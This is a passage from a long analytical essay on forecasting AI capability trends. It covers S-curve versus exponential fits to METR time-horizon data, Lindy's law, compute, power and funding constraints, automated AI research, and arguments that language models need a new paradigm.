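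In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tried to forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave from data available before it. In their model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. The epidemic shrinks if enough of them stay confined, and otherwise returns to exponential growth at a slower rate. The curve of cases bends downwards either way, so a bend doesn't show that a peak is coming.

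The model was fitted to official figures up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown, and matched the past data well. But its 95 percent interval for the future ranged from the epidemic flattening to continued exponential growth. The model gave a 26 percent chance that the epidemic would peak at all.

The peak came around 18 April. That doesn't make the forecast wrong. An event with a 26 percent chance happens fairly often, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. AI developers can also respond to a slowdown by moving money and researchers to another method, and no curve fitted to the earlier data would include the effect.

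Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated error-free figures from their own model, using settings under which confinement fails to stop the epidemic. Fitting the model to those figures still produced a wide range of forecasts, including a 3 percent chance that confinement would succeed. After the real peak, the model's estimates of when Spain's epidemic would end spanned about three months.

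The AI equivalent of Spain's slower exponential would be a change in doubling time from four months to eight. On a chart, the first months after that change would look much like the start of a plateau.

### How far off a fitted ceiling can be

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the error in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They simulated data from S-curves with known ceilings, added noise, and fitted about 35,000 curves to see how often the fits recovered those ceilings. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one with 90 percent confidence. Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives the confidence as 95 percent.

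An error of 20 percent would be good enough for most purposes, but the rule is hard to use. A forecaster has to know roughly where the ceiling is to know that the data cover half the curve. Measurements of time horizons also have errors much larger than 10 percent.

Modis, who has fitted logistic curves for decades and defends their use, warns that every fitting program tends to set the ceiling too low. To compensate, he fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

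Knowing something about the underlying process helps in estimating where a curve will level off. In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a curve's ceiling from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Individual estimates still varied a lot, and nobody knows the true growth rate of AI capability in advance.

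Sometimes a curve must level off because the test has a maximum score. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 blog post, criticises charts in which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, fitted exponentials to scores that can't exceed 100 percent. One of those curves, based on five results from a test that compares AI's work with that of human experts, was due to pass 100 percent within about six weeks. The post is right that an exponential can't describe such scores for long. But it also concludes that the charts are evidence of slowing progress in AI, which doesn't follow, because the scores may be flattening only because they are nearing the test's maximum.

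### The sigmoid fit to METR's data

Time horizons have no maximum, so they avoid that problem. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. They said that continued exponential growth was also plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

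Their result depends heavily on the choice of scale. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself, minimizing the average squared error in raw time. Suppose a curve predicts four minutes for an early model whose horizon was two minutes, and 151 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137. The first prediction is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 4 to the total squared error, while the second is wrong by only 10 percent but adds 196. On a logarithmic scale, the first error would count about 50 times as much as the second.

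A fit in raw time therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on the years of doubling before them, so small differences between those models' scores can move the inflection point a long way. METR rejects logistic fits for this reason, saying that small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" when the data cover only the left side of the curve.

Ge and colleagues also compared how closely five curves matched the data. Three belong to a second model, which multiplies a system's base ability by its reasoning ability to get its horizon. The last column is the square root of the published error, which gives a typical error in minutes.

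| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it had two advantages. It was the only curve fitted to minimise this particular error, and it has three adjustable numbers where METR's exponential has two. The product of two exponentials, in the last row, can come very close to a plain exponential, so it should be able to match the data about as well as METR's curve does. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead. They accept that the comparison isn't fair and that all the errors are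 in-sample, meaning measured on the same data used to fit the curves. A curve with a low in-sample error can still forecast badly.

Later models provide a fairer test. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR gave o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of 92 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, 110 minutes. The fitted curve's inflection point falls between the two, at roughly 100 minutes. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

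METR published its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. Cotra puts that estimate at about five hours. Eleven days after the paper, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95 percent interval was very wide, but even its lower bound, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, on harder tasks, is about eight times the ceiling, or three doublings above it.

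The exponential forecast was also too low, but by much less. In January, Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her calculation had the advantage of starting from a newer model, Opus 4.5.

In a post about mistaken S-curves, Astral Codex Ten ranks Ge and colleagues' forecast first, ahead of solar forecasts that kept expecting growth to level off. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third, because they repeatedly showed the fall slowing just after the latest data. The paper's version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, nonetheless has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past. The abstract also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and the curve's failure supports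 that recommendation.

### Multiplying S-curves

The model with two components is more interesting than the single curve. In it,

horizon = *c* × base × (1 + *g* × reasoning)

where base and reasoning are S-curves over time, *c* and *g* are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model but greatly improves one. On this account, base ability drove the early growth and began to level off, and reasoning then kept the total rising. The fit put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened.

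Their theorem describes a simplified version, the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection point. The slowdown is easy to derive. If a logistic curve has reached a share *s* of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is *k* × (1 − *s*), from the equation given earlier. When quantities are multiplied, their proportional growth rates add up. With *k* set to 1 for every component,

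growth rate of the product = (1 − *s*₁) + (1 − *s*₂) + … + (1 − *sₖ*)

Each bracket can only shrink because its share can only rise. With three components, the growth rate starts at about 3, then falls to about 2 once the first has levelled off, to 1 after the second, and towards zero after the third. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, so doubling takes three times as long when only one component is still growing as it did at the start.

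A fixed set of components can therefore keep a trend going for a while, but each doubling should take longer than the one before. METR's estimates of the doubling time have instead become shorter. They were about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023, and 3.6 months in the November update. Under this model, doublings can speed up only if a new component arrives.

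Reasoning was such a component. Because of the "1 +" in the fitted formula, it contributes almost nothing at first and adds to the growth rate later. But the formula also implies that this contribution peaks before reasoning reaches its inflection point, so both components should have been slowing by June 2026 at the latest. METR's November figure shows no sign of that, although a rate averaged over many months could hide a recent change. The date for base ability also looks doubtful, because it falls within the long flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began falling quickly again in 2026.

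A model that can gain a component whenever progress beats the forecast can't predict when progress will stop. This is true even if, as Ge and colleagues could reply, something new arrived in 2026, such as better pretraining or AI help with research. They recognise this limit and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

When Modis showed companies his forecasts, they often asked what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He asked how many times that had happened during the years covered by the data, and they always answered "many times", so the trend already reflected such launches. If AI breakthroughs have been just as regular, a forecaster who extends the trend is already accounting for the need for more of them. The argument's weakness for AI is that it rests on few examples. METR's record covers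 only seven years, and reasoning is the only breakthrough in it that Ge and colleagues model separately.

### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a better test of the recent trend. It fitted eight candidate curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, compared the curve's predictions with later results, then added the next result and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

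The candidate fits were a straight line, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that speed up. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, because Epoch AI used its logarithm.

The separate lines predicted best across the first three measures, where progress had sped up. They showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then a trend two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, but that index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

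None of the eight candidate curves levels off. The line with one bend could have shown a slowdown, but Epoch AI mainly tested whether progress was steady or speeding up, and its results can't rule out an approaching ceiling. The results support part of Ge and colleagues' account, since both studies found that reasoning models added a separate source of growth, but Epoch AI found no evidence that this source was running out.

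### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has lasted

If no curve can locate the end of a trend, a forecaster can still use the trend's age. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that understanding the process gives the best forecast. But for someone who treats AI as a black box, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

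He explains it with a geyser. If a sign says the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have had to arrive at an extraordinary moment. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The arithmetic assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. A trend that has lasted *T* years will end within the next *t* years only if we are in the last *t*/(*T* + *t*) of its life, so

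chance that it ends within *t* years = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

Alexander dates the present trend from 2019, so it is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or about 22 percent. The chance that it ends within seven years is 50 percent, and within 21 years, 75 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting date, and Alexander admits that his is somewhat arbitrary. Starting in 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition, gives 2/16, or about 13 percent. If the count starts in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and Epoch AI's trend changed, the result is 2/4, or 50 percent. The 2024 date may be the most faithful to the rule, because Alexander applies it to the time since a trend last changed shape.

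Any lasting change in speed counts as an end to the trend, including another acceleration. If the rest of the calculation is right, the chance of a plateau within two years must therefore be lower than 22 percent.

A more basic objection is that the rule works only for someone who knows nothing else. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a version of it in 1993, and the physicist Carlton Caves published critiques in 2000 and 2008. Sandberg and colleagues also advise caution. The rule gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180, which is absurd given what we know about human lifespans. We also know something about AI trends, though less. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for seven more years, it would reach about 140,000 working years, and nobody could measure how long people take on a task of that length. A forecaster who knows how quickly companies can build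 data centres, or how much they can afford to spend, should use that knowledge too.

Alexander would mostly agree, since he offers the rule as a default and asks sceptics to model the process or explain why they reject it. His argument works well against people who expect a plateau soon merely because all exponentials end, but it is a poor basis for confidence that the trend will last another seven years.

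### How soon a stop would show

A simple example shows how long it would take to notice that progress had stopped. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and measurements scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. An observer starts to worry when a new model falls two standard deviations, or one full doubling, below the trend.

If progress stops, the shortfall grows by one doubling every 3.6 months, so it reaches the threshold after about 3.6 months. If progress slows to half its speed, the shortfall grows half as fast and reaches the threshold after about 7.2 months. Telling a full stop from a halving also takes about 7.2 months, because the gap between the two cases grows by half a doubling every 3.6 months.

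The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. The larger scatter of 0.9 doublings comes from the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings.

| Normal doubling time | Scatter (doublings) | Full stop shows after | Halving shows, or the two can be told apart, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 0.5 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 3.6 months | 0.9 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
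| 7 months | 0.5 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 0.9 | 12.6 months | 25 months |

These delays are optimistic. After the 3.6 months in the first row, the average measurement would sit exactly on the threshold, so a single new model would have only an even chance of falling below it. Waiting until a model would almost certainly fall below it doubles the delay. Scatter can also cause false alarms. If it follows a bell curve, about 2 percent of models will fall more than two standard deviations below the trend by chance, so an observer who checks ten models has about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm.

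The example also assumes that the old trend is known exactly. METR's original estimate for models since 2023 was 165 days per doubling, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. Over a year, the ends of that interval differ by 1.1 doublings, which is more than the shortfall the observer is looking for. Uncertainty about how long people take on each task adds a little more. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals for individual horizons by 14 percent, and increasing the scatter by that much would lengthen the first delay to 4.1 months.

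A gradual S-curve would give even less warning than a sudden stop. At its inflection point, a logistic curve is one doubling below the exponential it initially followed. If the data scatter by half a doubling, an observer would therefore have an even chance of noticing the slowdown by the time the horizon had reached half its ceiling.

Epidemiologists face a similar delay even with daily figures. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, found that its method could detect the three turning points ten, five and seven days after they happened. Estimates of the maximum number of cases became useful soon after the last turning point. Data up to the next day implied a maximum of 223, and the estimate settled at about 249 over the following two weeks. But the first turning point, in late March, had also marked a real levelling off, and the outbreak began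 growing again a month later.

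## What could stop AI progress before general intelligence?

Forecasters have to look at what sustains AI progress, because the trend alone can't show where it will end. AI companies need growing supplies of chips, electricity, money and data. They also need these inputs to keep producing better AI, and a method that can reach general intelligence. Limited funding and long construction times will probably slow the growth of computing power around the end of the decade, and language models may lack an ability that only a new method can provide. Either problem could delay general intelligence by years, but neither looks permanent. Companies and governments could also deliberately pause the work.

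### Chips and electricity

The world's supply of AI computing power is still growing fast, though more slowly than before. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow to about the same rate.

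The leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports OpenAI's internal forecast that its data centres will draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If the figure is twelve gigawatts, OpenAI's power use would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

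The most common worry is electricity supply. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that the US grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, because expanding it is slow and requires permits. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projected that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. The agency expects late grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth.

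Industry analysts are much more optimistic. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at 40 sites, all due in 2027. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) They forecast more than 40 gigawatts of new capacity that year, and think the shortage could shift from power to chips. Running at 70 percent of capacity, 40 gigawatts would use about 245 terawatt-hours a year. That is nearly half the increase the International Energy Agency expects over five years, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The agency's solar projections were far too low for years, so this one may be too low as well. But SemiAnalysis sells data-centre forecasts, and large building projects often finish late.

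Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion site, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts and take four to five years to build. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. A company that wants to see whether one data centre is profitable before ordering a larger one must therefore wait longer each time. Building in phases, and opening each hall as soon as it is ready, shortens the wait.

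None of these constraints looks likely to halt AI progress before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be possible by then, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion in 2025 for computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy. It gave three credible reasons the pace could change: a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed progress up.

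### Money and data

Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the US economy.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year. It argues that funding can't keep up without an enormous commercial success by about 2029, and that the industry would then need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth.

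AI may well earn enough to justify continued investment. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it, so the present limit is not a lack of customers. People earn tens of trillions of dollars a year for their work, and a system that could do much of it would be worth trillions. But investors have to pay for each data centre before they know what the next model can do. A few disappointing years could end the funding, even if further spending would eventually have paid off.

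Training text is limited too. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public text are usable, and expected developers to use all of them between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four repetitions are almost as good as new text.

The quality of the training text may matter more than the quantity. A study by the Princeton student Jerry Han, which Patel funded, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and generate synthetic text. Models can also produce their own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This method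 helps much less with open-ended work, so a shortage of data is more likely to hold back some abilities than to stop all progress at once.

### What slower growth would do to the time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled the effect of slower growth in computing power. They assume that growth in the time horizon follows growth in computing power, partly because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. In their model, the slowdown delays long horizons by years relative to the trend.

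The table applies a simplified version of that assumption to METR's latest figures and shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 27 hours to 2,000, the illustrative working year used earlier. It assumes the horizon doubles every 3.6 months while computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. The last column also assumes that half of the horizon's growth would continue without any new chips. The third row shows roughly what would happen if budgets stopped growing and companies bought better chips for the same money.

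| Yearly growth in computing power | If the horizon depends entirely on it | If half of the growth is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.4-fold | 6.6 years | 2.9 years |
| None | Never | 3.7 years |

The slowdown in chip sales so far would delay AI progress by about half a year at most. A freeze in spending could delay it by only one year if researchers can keep finding better algorithms without more computing power, or by almost five if they can't.

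### Can better algorithms carry the load?

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. As evidence, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest models of 2024 used about 3 × 10^26. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic said only "most", so its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26.

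Some of the gains came after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

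Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The standard estimate, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The newer estimate includes post-training and measures the fall in computing power needed to match a level that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can copy known techniques or train on a stronger model's answers, so the higher estimate is weak evidence of how quickly the frontier would advance on a fixed supply of chips.

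Algorithmic progress also depends on computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that better algorithms have helped developers of large models more than developers of small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates why with invented numbers. A technique might save 10% of the computing power in a training run of 10^20 operations, but 75% in a run of 10^25. If someone discovers it when runs are small and companies then build bigger data centres, the gain looks like better software, although much of it came from the extra chips. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

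Davidson's concern is whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms with no new chips. Many models of this process depend on a ratio:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If AI does the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which increases research inputs. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1 and more time when *r* is below 1, though progress continues in either case.

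Davidson thinks that dependence on scale has only a small effect on *r*. In one of his examples, a company's 2026 algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 algorithms, but only 2.5 times as efficient if both years' models use the same computing power. Even a small correction can matter when *r* is near 1, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down. If research inputs had also grown 2.5-fold that year, the correction would lower *r* from 1.3 to 1. AI companies have the data to measure *r* properly, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

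### Does AI help offset harder research?

Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress requires growing research effort, which AI systems that do research could supply. The best evidence that they already do comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

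Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

There are at least two other explanations. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up in late 2025 because large-scale training in reasoning arrived there a year later than at OpenAI. That would be a one-off gain, and it would explain why each company sped up only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. He uses the formula

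software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power both grow by the same factor, computing power accounts for 45 percent of the gain. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and reducing that figure by 45 percent to exclude computing power's contribution leaves 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under half.

The same formula implies that if automation multiplied research labour by ten while the supply of chips stayed fixed, research would be 3.5 times as fast. A hundred times the labour would make it about 12.6 times as fast. A lack of chips for experiments would therefore limit automated research without stopping it. The gain would be much smaller if the formula is wrong and extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do without more experiments. Nobody has observed a company with a hundred times more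 research labour than its chips would normally support.

### Patel and Erdil on automated research

Patel's forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 depends on automated research. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and thinks other fields could follow as early as 2027. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, is more doubtful. In the discussion with Patel and Kokotajlo, he put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, well below Kokotajlo's estimate.

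Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what would happen if computing power stayed fixed. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to use the existing chips more and more efficiently, with each gain making the next one easier. Erdil accepts that this could happen, but thinks there isn't enough evidence that the loop would last through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He thinks AI research will be even easier to automate, because AI companies mostly want training recipes that work, and they can test those by experiment. Mathematicians, by contrast, want new concepts and theories, which AI still rarely produces. Patel also cites a researcher friend, Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the network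 design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a good metric before anyone can improve it, and that defining it is most of the work. In his reply, Patel lists several measures that would suit any paradigm, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests, but Wu's objection still has force, because deciding what to measure is part of research and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed. Since models are getting better at deciding what to measure, her objection is a better argument for a delay than for a permanent limit.

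Erdil's median estimate is now that AGI is 14 years away. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why it would take another three decades.

### The case that language models lack something

The best-known critics of language models are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build AI that learns a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of actions. The AI would learn largely from video and other sensory data, and it would predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every word or pixel. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

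One of LeCun's older arguments was that errors accumulate. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, then

chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error at each token, independently of the others, the chance of an output with no errors is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. This would severely limit models that couldn't correct their errors, but models have learned to detect and fix their mistakes. They now write proofs and programs far longer than 10,000 tokens, and computers check the results.

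In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus pointed out that both models did better when they could run code, a symbolic tool. This supports critics who doubt that scaling alone is enough. But developers added the tools without abandoning language models, so the improvement doesn't show that the present approach has reached its limit.

The strongest argument in 2026 that AI progress could stop before general intelligence is about learning. Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Most models also stop learning when their training ends. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, and that current AI is worse than people at almost everything.

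The comparison with children exaggerates the gap, because children also see, touch and experiment, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. Still, a large gap probably remains. Kokotajlo expects automated research to close it quickly. Nobody has shown whether gradual changes to language models can close it.

### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that general intelligence would not be far away even if it needed a new paradigm, as critics claim. Scott Alexander lists the main advances that led to today's models and applies Lindy's law to them. The last advance as large as the transformer came nine years ago, so he expects the next in about nine years. He expects one as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in about 16 years.

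The earlier formula, *t*/(*T* + *t*), also gives the chance that the next advance comes within *t* years, which is 25 percent when *t* is a third of *T*. Alexander therefore gives a 25 percent chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and of one as large as deep learning within about five. The table extends his calculation to the two older advances on his list.

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within |
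|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years |

The answer depends mostly on how much has to change. Alexander thinks LeCun wants to replace language models with another kind of deep learning, which fits the first row, while Marcus's proposal might fit any of the first three rows. Alexander thinks general intelligence will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is a neural network, and will probably use deep learning.

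His list also includes a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and the next advance in 2010. In 1976, nine years into that gap, the same rule would have given an even chance of the next advance by 1985. It would also have given a 21 percent chance of waiting until at least 2010, so the gap doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how long a wait can be consistent with it.

A more serious objection is that the calculation predicts the next large advance of any kind, which might not be one that general intelligence needs. If general intelligence needs continual learning, for example, a breakthrough in generating video wouldn't supply it. General intelligence might also need more than one breakthrough.

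Research also gets harder. Alexander replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He expects the next AI paradigm sooner than Lindy's law predicts because, he says, AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace. In drug discovery, though, companies spent far more for decades without getting many more drugs.

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building up scale, and they now have the chips. If progress with language models stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had, and then progress would resume from the same point.

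A delay of only a few months is optimistic. Speech recognition made little progress for years before neural networks revived it, and neural networks lacked enough data and computing power for more than two decades after 1986. Today's companies have far more researchers and a huge number of fairly general-purpose chips, so the next delay could well be shorter. Reasoning models arrived while OpenAI's pretraining was stalled, which supports Alexander here. But a method that learned from physical experience would need data that no company has yet collected at internet scale.

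### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that no practical amount of training can produce human-like intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people might behave in them. She has to find a program of limited size that gives an acceptable response to new situations slightly more often than chance:

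chance of an acceptable response ≥ acceptable responses / all possible responses + a small margin

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that an efficient method for the engineer's task would also solve a problem that is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. If those problems have no efficient method, even one that uses random choices, neither does the engineer's task. As the situations become more complex, the computing power she needs soon exceeds anything available. They conclude that people won't build human-like AI this way in the foreseeable future, however impressive their systems look.

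The proof assumes that the engineer has perfect data and needs very little accuracy, so noisy data or a stricter standard would only make her task harder. Its weak point is an assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed, which Michael Guerzhoy argues is unjustified in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The proof requires a learning method to handle any distribution it constructs, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. Real behaviour has patterns, and a system may be able to learn those without being able to learn everything else. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

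Other proofs of this kind have had little practical effect. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of three units is NP-complete in the worst case. Engineers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because they rarely meet the worst case and don't need a perfect solution. Language models also predict human text far better than chance, which would be surprising if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the proof assumes.

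The theorem also concerns behaving like a person, whereas general intelligence here means matching skilled people at tasks. A program can write a mathematical proof or audit accounts without choosing as a person would. These replies show that the theorem doesn't rule out reaching general intelligence through machine learning, but they don't prove that machine learning will get there.

### Physical limits

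Physics sets a minimum energy for computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

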